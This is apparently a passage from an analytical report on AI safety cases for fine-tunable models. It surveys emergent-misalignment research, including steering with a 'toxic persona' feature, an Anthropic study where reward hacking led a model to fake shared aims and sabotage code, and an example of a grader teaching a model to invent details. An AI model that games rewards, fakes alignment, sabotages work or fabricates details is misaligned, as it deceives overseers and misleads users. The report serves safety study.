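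A model can lack refusals without being broadly misaligned, and it can become more misaligned without refusing less. Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, a version that OpenAI never trained to refuse harmful queries. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment questions because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the normal GPT-4o did. On EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built, two of Google's Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after training on harmful data but also misbehaved more.

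Refusal loss therefore undermines the misuse argument, while emergent misalignment mainly undermines the alignment argument.

### Why a narrow file has broad effects

Wang and colleagues think that the misaligned character was in the model before fine-tuning. During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, it learns to imitate many kinds of writer and speaker, including cruel and dishonest ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes bad answers more likely. If the model can already imitate a malicious character, strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the fine-tuning data, and it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

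Suppose, using invented figures, that the model can write either as a careful assistant or as a malicious character, and that the assistant starts out 1,000 times as likely. On an ordinary coding request, the assistant leaves a security hole 5% of the time and the malicious character 90% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds on the malicious character by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and after three of them the odds have gone from 1,000 to 1 against to nearly 6 to 1 in favour. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both would write it, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds hardly move, which fits the teaching control. Real training is much less tidy, and GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably after training on 6,000 flawed answers. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training should favour a malicious character over a sloppy programmer, who would write much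 the same code.

The evidence comes from GPT-4o's internal activity, which Wang and colleagues split into 2.1 million components using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. People can try to label each component by looking at the text that activates it. The team picked the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and tested them by "steering", which means artificially adding a component to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten had the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one in the set they compared. Several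 of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

Characters such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" appeared by name in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned reasoning models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open-weight models. Steering with single components produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the source of these components and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

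Steering shows that these components can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning may also work through others. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and that no single component matched any of the patterns. Their insecure-code models tended to talk about gaining control or to violate privacy, while the bad-advice models tended to give harmful advice.

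Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, compare two changes to a model's weights that could each fit a training file of bad medical advice. One makes the model give bad answers only on medical questions, and the other makes it give bad answers generally. They found that the general change is much easier to reach, judging by how efficient and stable each one is. This is compatible with the persona explanation, which describes what the general change consists of.

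In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow change by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a file of risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They hoped that some runs would learn the file equally well and behave better elsewhere, but found no meaningful difference. In most of their runs across other models and files, the better a model had learned its file, the more misaligned it was. In this search they tried only one kind of adjustment on one model and one file, so other methods may still produce the narrow change. The two papers suggest that a provider using ordinary settings shouldn't expect to get it by luck.

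Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues for a third explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the alignment training a developer did before release, so older behaviour returns. He compared three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the raw pre-trained model, the finished assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. He measured the probability each assigned to a harmful answer from Betley and colleagues' study. The assistant gave it a low probability, while the pre-trained and insecure-code versions gave it much higher and very similar ones. When prompted to continue "I wish I could", the assistant favoured words like "help", while the other two spread probability over words that included "control" and "erase".

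Erosion explains refusal loss after harmless training quite well, but it does not easily explain why Wang and colleagues' helpful-only model became misaligned, since that model had no refusal training to lose. It had learned to be a helpful assistant, though, and training on bad advice could have eroded that. Zhang and colleagues compared seven misaligned models with their pre-trained versions on 320 harmfulness questions. The scores differed significantly in all seven cases, and the question-by-question correlation averaged about 0.3. The misaligned models somewhat resembled the pre-trained ones but had not simply reverted to them.

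If the damage comes from the character that the answers imply, developers should be able to prevent much of it by checking the data. But if training weakens alignment regardless of content, the amount of training matters more, and even a perfect data check would leave a problem. Both effects could occur in the same fine-tuning job.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, treat the effect as ordinary generalisation and reject explanations based on personas. Before any fine-tuning, they averaged a model's internal activity on the training prompts to get a central point, then measured how far 822 real user prompts lay from it. After fine-tuning, they scored the model's answers to those user prompts for "evilness". Answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to score higher. Across 12 combinations of model and training file, the average rank correlation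 between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. These figures slightly overstate the link, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the internal layer that worked best, although many other layers showed the same trend.

Li and colleagues found that rewriting a training file in another format without changing its content, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut the share of misaligned answers by about half on average. This may partly explain why training on bad advice causes more misalignment than training on bad code, since advice looks more like the test questions. They also tested an earlier claim that models trained on different bad data become misaligned along the same internal direction. The claim held among files in a chat or advice format, but not between those and code. When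 they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Their case against personas is weaker. They told models in the prompt to be evil, and found that on average the bad behaviour did not depend on distance from any training file, as it did in the fine-tuned models. But the results varied widely, and one of the four prompted models showed a trend as strong as its fine-tuned version did. The result is also evidence only against a complete change of character. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona that appears mostly in situations resembling the training data, which is close to what Dubiński and colleagues found when they added classroom notes to their questions.

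### What the sceptics dispute

Published misalignment rates depend on how the answers are scored. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored existing model answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also note that many studies use a judge prompt with a leading phrase about the answer being possibly harmful. Judge models also agree only moderately with people. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand and found a correlation of 0.60 with their judge, which they considered reliable enough.

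Small question sets make this worse. Studies often use about 50 questions and sometimes fewer than ten, and the fall from 20% to 6% in Betley and colleagues' results shows how much the choice of questions matters. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary customer would see a harmful answer, because researchers wrote the questions to give a misaligned model opportunities to answer harmfully. Some questions also overlap with the training data. A model trained on risky financial advice will probably give more of it when asked about making a quick buck, so *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* excludes such answers.

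Gupta and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that unusual data alone might cause misalignment. They trained Llama3.1-8B on answers expressing unpopular aesthetic tastes, none of them harmful, and 5.88% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. If any unusual dataset can have this effect, a study should subtract it before attributing misalignment to the harmfulness of its data. The secure-code control does not rule out this explanation, because GPT-4o would have written good code anyway, so the data was not unusual. The teaching control is better because it contains the same unusual answers, though they are less surprising when the user asks for them.

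The objection weakens the claim that a malicious persona causes the misalignment, because researchers must first rule out that odd data alone explains it. It also gives providers more reason to worry, because many customers have odd data, and fine-tuning on it could cause misalignment even if the data is harmless.

### What this does to the closeness claim

Developer C argued that because the training file was narrow, the change in behaviour would be narrow too, and so the base model's test results on other subjects still hold. Betley and colleagues' result shows that the first step can fail. It hardly matters whether the rate is 20% or 6%, because C was relying on a general rule and the original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the main questions.

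The experiments do not weaken the absence claim. They do not weaken inability arguments either, because they changed what models tend to do, with no sign that the models became more capable.

C could also be weakened to the claim that very few customers' files have this effect. The evidence is consistent with this. Training on secure code or correct advice did no harm in these experiments, and most of the files that did harm were wrong throughout. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for health, and 75% for code. Few honest customers have data that bad. However, Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers from models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code when they asked for the answer as a Python string.

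To defend the weaker claim, C needs evidence of how often real fine-tuning jobs produce misaligned models. The researchers built their own training files or used public ones, many of them designed to cause trouble, so their results don't show whether this happens in one customer job in ten or one in 10,000. Providers have the files that customers upload, and could test a sample of the resulting models with the same kind of questions.

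## Withholding fine-tuning altogether

To defend the closeness claim, Developer C would have to study the models its customers make. A developer that sells no fine-tuning has no such models to study. Its safety argument can instead use the single premise that no one outside the developer can fine-tune the model.

The premise "No one outside the developer can fine-tune this model" covers cloud companies that host the model, research partners and anyone who steals the weights, as well as ordinary customers. It means that these groups are unable to fine-tune the model, which is stronger than saying that they don't or that the developer doesn't sell fine-tuning. But it applies to only one set of weights, so it doesn't rule out customers fine-tuning last year's model.

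### Which closed models outsiders can fine-tune

OpenAI is partway through closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It shut out new customers on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI plans to remove the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October 2026. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, so a customer who starts a job on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result.

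OpenAI never offered its newest models through its public fine-tuning service. In April 2026, the month before it began closing the service, its public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as open to fine-tuning. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that customers could choose only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI was therefore already withholding fine-tuning of its best models, and the wind-down extends this to the older ones.

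Anthropic has offered customers very little fine-tuning. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, generally available in November 2024, in a single region (*Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). AWS trains a copy of the model that only the customer can use. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, listed no other Claude model that customers could fine-tune.

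The table shows which closed models outsiders could fine-tune in 2026, according to the companies that sell the service.

| Developer | Models | Seller | Who can start a job | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI, November |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers | Microsoft, May |
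| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Microsoft | Customers who were already fine-tuning them by 31 March | Microsoft, May |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Microsoft | Invited customers only | Microsoft, June |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud | Google's cloud customers | Google Cloud, November |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud | Google's cloud customers | Google Cloud, August |
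| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | AWS | AWS customers | AWS, July |
| Amazon | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite | AWS | AWS customers | AWS, July |

Most of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are small, old or both. Google Cloud released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November 2026, and their long feature lists do not include tuning. Customers can tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the previous generation. GPT-5 was a flagship when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but OpenAI has since replaced it several times. The premise that developers withhold fine-tuning is therefore probably true of most of the best closed models today and false of many older ones.

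This was less true a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies on whether they publish their models' weights and whether they sell fine-tuning. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba kept the weights of their flagship models private. Of these five, only Google sold fine-tuning of its flagship, then Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published their flagships' weights, so they could not use the premise in safety arguments for those models. The same holds for the smaller models that four of the five had published, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma.

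### Why this is the strongest premise

If no fine-tuned version of a model exists, the developer does not need to know how fine-tuning generalises. Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow dataset can have broad effects, and about how large those effects are. The developer's safety argument does not depend on the answers, and it would not weaken if someone discovered a new kind of harmless-looking data that corrupts models.

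The evidence is also easy to gather. An auditor can read the contracts and logs, open a customer account, and try to start a training job. Checking a data screen is harder because the auditor would have to guess which files an attacker or a careless customer might upload.

However, the premise only supports applying results from the model the developer tested to the model customers use. It does not make results from poor tests more reliable.

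### Every sales channel

A developer that sells a model through several companies has to establish for each one that outsiders cannot fine-tune the model. OpenAI's timetable ends outside fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 after 6 January 2027, but Microsoft sells the same model and sets its own dates. According to Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), customers can train GPT-4.1 until Microsoft retires the base model, and can run what they have trained for a year after that. Microsoft also advertised that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

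Each extra sales channel adds some doubt that fine-tuning is unavailable everywhere. Suppose a developer sells a model directly and through three cloud companies, and a reviewer is 99% sure, independently for each channel, that nobody can fine-tune it there. The reviewer's confidence in the premise is then 0.99⁴, or about 96%. With the chemists' figures from earlier (a = 0.99 and b = 0.5), the chance that the conclusion is wrong is 2.9%, compared with 1.5% for a developer with one channel. The developer can remove most of the added risk by banning fine-tuning in each contract and checking that the cloud companies comply.

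Cloud companies have some reason to want developers to offer fine-tuning, because it helps them sell. Microsoft reported that hundreds of customers had sent trillions of tokens (the word fragments used to measure usage) through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A cloud company with customers like that will press a developer to keep fine-tuning available.

### Older models still in service

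Ending new fine-tuning jobs does not remove the models that customers have already made. Between 6 and 14 January 2027, nobody will be able to create a fine-tuned model on OpenAI's own service, but customers will still be running existing ones. OpenAI has not published how many there are. Some may run for longer, because OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. On Microsoft's service, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o can run until 31 March 2027.

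Whether these models matter depends on the developer's claim. If the safety case covers only the newest model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o is out of scope. If the developer claims that the public can't get weapon instructions from any of its products, the older models count, although the developer may be able to show that they know too little to be dangerous. That defense works less well for a claim that the products don't deceive or sabotage, because researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

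OpenAI also decided which customers would keep access based on whether, and how recently, they had used the service. This reduces the number of new fine-tuned models, but unlike vetting, it provides little evidence that the remaining customers are trustworthy or that their data is sound.

### A commitment or a product decision

OpenAI's page gives no reason, safety-related or otherwise, for ending fine-tuning. It mentions safety only in general terms, for instance in saying that the company retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, and that it may give less notice of a model's retirement because of safety concerns. In an email to customers, quoted by a developer in the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI said it was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". That developer suspected cost-cutting, and another guessed that OpenAI was short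 of computing power, but neither had inside knowledge. The timetable doesn't look like a response to an urgent danger, because existing customers could continue training for eight months.

While the restriction lasts, the premise that nobody can fine-tune the model holds whether the company stopped selling the service to protect the public or to free up chips. But the reason helps predict how long the restriction will last. A company that stopped because it was short of chips may start again when it has more.

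Google has already reversed a restriction of this kind. In December 2025, Google Cloud let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller models. The Gemini 3 models launched without tuning, though Google never said the gap was permanent. In spring 2026, a customer asked about it in the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, because the 2.5 Pro model behind his product was due to shut down in June. By the end of July, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples, and in November Google made tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. A safety case written in April that assumed nobody outside Google could tune a Gemini 3 model would have been out of date within about three months.

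A developer that wants to use the premise should turn its product decision not to offer fine-tuning into a commitment. Its published safety framework could state that it will not offer fine-tuning of the model, name the people who can change this, and require a new safety case before any change. The last condition matters most because it leaves the developer free to sell fine-tuning later, but prevents the product team from launching the service while the company still relies on an argument that assumes there isn't one.

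### What the premise does not cover

Even a perfectly enforced ban leaves four ways for a model to misbehave much as a badly fine-tuned one would.

Customers can change a model's behaviour through the prompt, without changing its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) placed examples of narrowly bad answers in the prompt and then asked unrelated questions. With 64 examples, three leading models gave misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. With 256 examples, the highest rate was 58%. The team also had models reason step by step before answering. In about two-thirds of the misaligned cases they read, the model justified its answer by taking on a reckless or dangerous persona. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for fine-tuned models.

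If each example takes 150 tokens, a prompt with 256 examples takes 38,400 tokens, which is less than 4% of what Gemini 4 Neon accepts in one request. A company that puts such a prompt in front of every user's question would have something close to a misaligned fine-tuned model, with no training job in the logs.

Unlike the effect of fine-tuning, however, this effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, which the provider can see and filter each time. Honest customers are also unlikely to fill a prompt with 256 harmful answers. More importantly for a safety case, the developer can reproduce the attack before release because it has the same weights that the customer will use, whereas it cannot test a model that a customer has yet to fine-tune. The experiment therefore shows a possible gap in the tests of the original model, which a developer can close by testing with such prompts.

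The developer's own training can also cause misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through invented documents added to its training or through the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also became more likely to cooperate with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage the research project's code.

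Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat-like conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer that tested it only by chatting would have passed it. The remedies the team found included preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which kept the cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour. The team had chosen tasks on which cheating was possible and given the model a head start, so the result does not show that any released Claude model is misaligned. Because no outsider was involved, a ban on customer fine-tuning gives no protection against this kind of misalignment, and the developer has to rely on its tests of the finished model.

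A developer may also release several versions of one model. Google sells "cyber" versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon for approved defensive security work, and the technical names of both include the word "permissive". Whether or not Google made these versions by further training, they presumably refuse differently from the ordinary models. If so, test results for the ordinary models do not automatically apply to them, even though no customer has fine-tuned anything.

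Withholding fine-tuning still leaves the risk that someone steals the weights. A thief could then fine-tune the model on any data for as long as they could afford, and the provider would not see the files or the results. Strictly, theft makes the premise false, but an auditor who checked the service, the contracts and the training logs would not find out. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that its security is good enough against the thieves it is worried about, which may be much weaker than the rest of its safety case. Withholding fine-tuning removes the easiest route for a criminal with a credit card, but the security of the weights matters far more against a state intelligence service.

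### What withholding costs

Customers who can't tune a closed model may instead tune an open one, whose weights anyone can download. In *Request*, a Google forum thread, a customer named Austin asked for tuning of Gemini 3.1, and others wanted the same access. Another customer in the thread ran a Korean document-editing service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro and expected to have to move to entirely different platforms and models. Moving is easy because the cloud companies sell open and closed models side by side. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* also lists gpt-oss-20b. A customer can also download an open model and train it without any provider checking the data or the result.

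Customers who are refused fine-tuning can tune an open model instead. This weakens the argument that withholding benefits the public, but withholding still works as a premise in the developer's safety case, which counts only harm done with its own model. If a hundred careless customers take their data elsewhere, the safety case improves while the public may be no better off. How much this matters depends on the harm. Withholding still helps prevent chemical weapons misuse as long as open models contain less of the relevant knowledge than the closed one. But a customer-service bot that starts giving cruel advice does as much damage when it is built on an open model. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers move, and a handful of forum posts is too little evidence to tell.

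Prompts can replace some fine-tuning, and more of it as models get better at following instructions, but they don't suit everyone. The forum post *Allowlist request* came from a customer who was building a real-time interview tool, had run out of ways to improve the prompt, and needed fast replies from a small model.

Withholding fine-tuning also hinders people who test models from outside. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and Qi and colleagues used the same service to show that a few examples could remove refusals. Once a developer closes its service, outside researchers can no longer run such experiments on its models unless it makes an exception for them.

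In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access for outside evaluators into three kinds. Black-box access lets them send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access is full access, including fine-tuning. Evaluators usually get black-box access and little time. Apollo, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would reduce false negatives, cases in which evaluators miss a model's dangerous ability. An argument that a model is too weak to cause harm is especially vulnerable to false negatives, since the usual way to find out what a model can do at its best is to fine-tune it.

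Giving evaluators access also has risks, because an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers learns how to get around them, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this with ordinary security measures such as confidentiality agreements, records of everything an evaluator does, and accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators could also work through a controlled interface, so that they never hold the weights. Building and running all this would be a real burden on staff, but it would serve a few dozen known people, whereas a commercial service is open to anyone who signs up.

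If outside evaluators can fine-tune the model, the premise that no one outside the developer can do so is false. The developer should reword it to say that no one outside the developer can fine-tune the model and put the result into use. Strict reviewers may prefer the original wording because it is easier to check. With the new wording, an auditor also has to confirm that the evaluators' versions stayed inside the controlled interface and that the developer deleted them afterwards. This means checking a few more entries in the same logs, but the exception lets the developer learn what fine-tuning would do to the model if the premise ever failed.

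## Allowing only approved customers

A developer can choose to sell fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted. Its safety argument then includes the premise that it knows and trusts everyone who can fine-tune the model. An auditor can check who has access against a list of accounts, but whether to trust those customers is a judgement about their intentions. Even if that judgement is right, the developer still has to show that trustworthy customers will produce models that behave acceptably.

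### What the programmes check

Some approval programmes require little more than proof of the customer's identity. One is the organisation verification that OpenAI required in 2025 for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and intended use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the business for risk. An individual has to photograph a passport or similar document and sometimes take a selfie. The verification doesn't cover training data. It can be quick. A user who described the o4-mini service in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* uploaded photographs of an ID and a face, and OpenAI accepted them immediately.

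OpenAI intended verification to curb deliberate misuse. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports that the company attributed the measure to a "small minority of developers" who intentionally break its policies. In the article, Avivah Litan of Gartner, a research firm, called the measure a "baby step".

Microsoft is more selective with GPT-5, inviting customers to fine-tune it through the staff who manage their accounts. When Microsoft (2026) moved the service out of preview in May, it promised approved customers production-grade support and commitments. The announcement gives no criteria for approval.

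AWS's Nova Forge programme lets customers build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* tells customers to request access and wait for an email from the Nova team. The prerequisites in AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* are mostly technical, such as having administrator rights on the account. AWS examines purpose more closely when customers want looser content moderation on certain Nova models. They must ask an account manager whether their business model is appropriate.

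The provider learns most about a customer when its own staff help to train the model. Under OpenAI's *Custom Models* programme, which dates from the GPT-4 period, OpenAI researchers worked with selected organisations that had billions of tokens of their own data, and each organisation had exclusive use of the resulting model. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning*, a private preview announced in June 2026, is available through the company's Forward Deployed Engineers. These programmes aim to make models more useful to large customers, so the staff involved may not be looking for safety problems, but they are close enough to the work to notice some.

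Customers also make promises. Thinking Machines, a company that mainly fine-tunes open-weight models, requires them under its *Service Terms of Use* to follow an acceptable-use policy, take responsibility for everything done from their users' accounts, and report stolen or misused accounts immediately. A customer whose fine-tuned model starts giving cruel advice wouldn't have to report it under that last rule, because nobody has misused an account.

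### What vetting can and cannot show

Vetting establishes identity reasonably well. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new company name. The rule was weaker in April 2025, when one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days.

Purpose is harder to establish, because the provider mostly has to take the customer's word for it. But if a customer says it is building a tax assistant and then uploads questions about nerve agents, the false statement is evidence that gives the provider grounds to close the account, and perhaps to sue. Legal accountability also deters customers with something to lose, such as a company with assets and a named director.

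Vetting customers provides no evidence about how their data will change the model. Stanford HAI distinguished adversarial from benign fine-tuning, and the same distinction applies here. A shift is malicious if the customer wants the model to behave badly, and accidental if they want something else, in which case they may never notice the change. Vetting looks for signs of bad intent, so it can't identify customers who will cause an accidental shift.

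Suppose an insurer with a registered address, a sensible plan and no wish to harm anyone gets approval to train a model to write claim reports. Its grader gives high scores to reports that mention the policy number, the date and the cause of damage, so the model learns to invent these details when they aren't in the file. Microsoft warns customers in its instructions for reinforcement fine-tuning that if scores on the training data diverge from scores on held-back data, the model may be reward hacking and the grader needs more work. But the insurer's grader would make the same mistake on both sets of data, so the two scores would rise together.

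The insurer would then have a model that had learned to make things up. Reward hacking sometimes spread into wider misbehaviour in the experiments described earlier. It is hard to predict whether that would happen here, and checking the insurer's registration doesn't help.

In a mixed case, the customer is honest but someone else has tampered with its data. A charity that trains a support chatbot on posts from a public forum will also train it on whatever an attacker has posted there. The shift is malicious, but vetting the charity would not catch the attacker.

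### An example with 2,000 jobs

How much vetting helps depends on what share of the shifts in model behaviour are malicious rather than accidental. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider runs 2,000 fine-tuning jobs a year. Malicious customers submit 1% of them, or 20 jobs, and all succeed in making a harmful model. Of the remaining 1,980 jobs, 0.5%, or 9.9, shift the model's behaviour by accident. The provider then introduces vetting that stops 90% of the malicious customers and has no effect on the honest ones.

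| | Malicious jobs | Accidental shifts | Total bad jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 20 | 9.9 | 29.9 |
| Vetting stops 90% of malicious customers | 2 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Vetting stops all malicious customers | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Vetting cuts the bad jobs from about 30 to about 12, and about ten of those 12 are accidents. Perfect vetting would remove only about two more, so a provider in this position should spend any additional money on preventing or detecting accidents.

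How much vetting helps depends on the accident rate, which the published experiments don't give for real customers. At 0.05%, there would be about one accident a year, and vetting would cut the total from 21 to 3. At 2%, there would be about 40 accidents, and vetting would cut the total only from about 60 to 42. A provider that wants to rely on vetting therefore needs to know its accident rate, which it can't learn from the vetting.

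Counting jobs also treats all bad jobs as equally harmful. If the claim is that the public cannot get weapon instructions, a job by someone who wants a weapon is much worse than an accident. If one malicious job does as much harm as 20 accidents, vetting cuts the total harm by about 88%, from 410 units to 50. This gives a developer making a misuse argument a strong reason to vet customers, but the weighting doesn't apply to an alignment argument, where accidents get full weight.

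Even for misuse, the 90% figure probably overstates how much vetting reduces the risk. The customers it stops are likely to be the careless ones, who use a false name or give a silly reason. Someone with money and patience can register a real company, so the two malicious jobs that remain may be the most dangerous of the original 20.

Accidents matter for misuse too, because an approved customer may unknowingly weaken a model's refusals and then open it to the public.

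### Does approval make accidents easier to catch?

Defenders of approval can reply that, besides keeping out bad customers, it brings reporting duties, a smaller customer base and closer monitoring, all of which could help with accidents.

Reporting duties help if the customer notices that something is wrong. Suppose a fine-tuned model handles 500 requests a day and gives a harmful answer once in 5,000 requests, or about once every ten days. If one in ten people who see a harmful answer complains, the customer will hear about it roughly every 100 days. A duty to report ensures that the complaint reaches the provider, but it doesn't make the complaint come sooner. It works better for frequent, obvious misbehaviour, such as a chatbot that insults people, than for a made-up figure in a claim report, which looks like an ordinary mistake. The contract would also have to require customers to report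 changes in the model's behaviour, not just stolen accounts.

Running fewer jobs helps more. With an accident rate of 0.5% per job, a provider that runs 2,000 jobs a year is almost certain to have at least one accident. With 200 jobs, the chance is about 63%, and with 20 it is about 10%. But the risk depends on the number of fine-tuned models that customers put into use, which can be much larger than the number of customers. OpenAI advises customers to test the model as it trains and revise the data or grader if needed, so one customer may run dozens of jobs. If each of 20 approved customers put 100 versions into use over a year, the total would again be 2,000, although versions trained on similar data would tend to go wrong together.

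Approved customers can also make bigger changes. Nova Forge customers can start from checkpoints saved at any phase of Amazon's training and blend their data with Amazon's. If they start from an early checkpoint, the provider can learn very little from the base model's test results, because the customer's model isn't a small change to the model Amazon tested. AWS supplies a toolkit for aligning the result with its responsible-AI guidelines, but that involves more training, and the finished model still needs its own tests. The accident rate could well be higher among a few approved customers than on an open service, so a developer shouldn't assume the two rates are the same.

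Closer monitoring is the most promising part of the reply. With 20 models in use, the provider's staff could question each one on subjects far from the customer's task, read samples of its answers and withdraw it within a day if necessary. Microsoft's service already pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once it has cost $5,000, and the customer can then resume it with no further cost limit. The pause is meant to control spending, but in an invitation-only programme Microsoft could also use it to examine the partly trained model.

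Providers could also study accidents across customers. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, it offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, according to Sharma's *Fine-tuning updates*. OpenAI wanted the data to improve its future models, but a provider could offer the same discount to learn how often honest customers' data produces a misaligned model.

Large customers, however, often pay for privacy. Microsoft describes Frontier Tuning as reinforcement learning inside the customer's own "compliance boundary", and Nova Forge lets customers run their reward functions in their own environment. Under arrangements like these, the provider may see less of an approved customer's training than of an anonymous customer's job on an ordinary service. The developer should check what its staff can see before claiming in a safety case that it monitors approved customers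 more closely.

The reply therefore succeeds when few models are in use, the provider examines each one for changes outside the customer's task, and it can withdraw any of them quickly. A programme like Custom Models could meet these conditions if the researchers who helped with the training also tested the models. Organisation verification can't, because an ID check gives the provider no information about the finished model. When the reply succeeds, it does so mainly because the provider examines each model, and approving customers helps by keeping the number of models small enough to examine.

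### Approval to use a model

Approval to use a model is different from approval to fine-tune it, but the two are easy to confuse because providers describe both as access. In 2025, Microsoft required customers to register and meet its eligibility criteria to use GPT-5, and fine-tuning it now requires a separate invitation. OpenAI also warns that approval for one product does not necessarily grant access to another.

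The limited releases of June 2026 restricted who could use the models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The administration was worried about cyberattacks. Earlier that month, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline days after releasing them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

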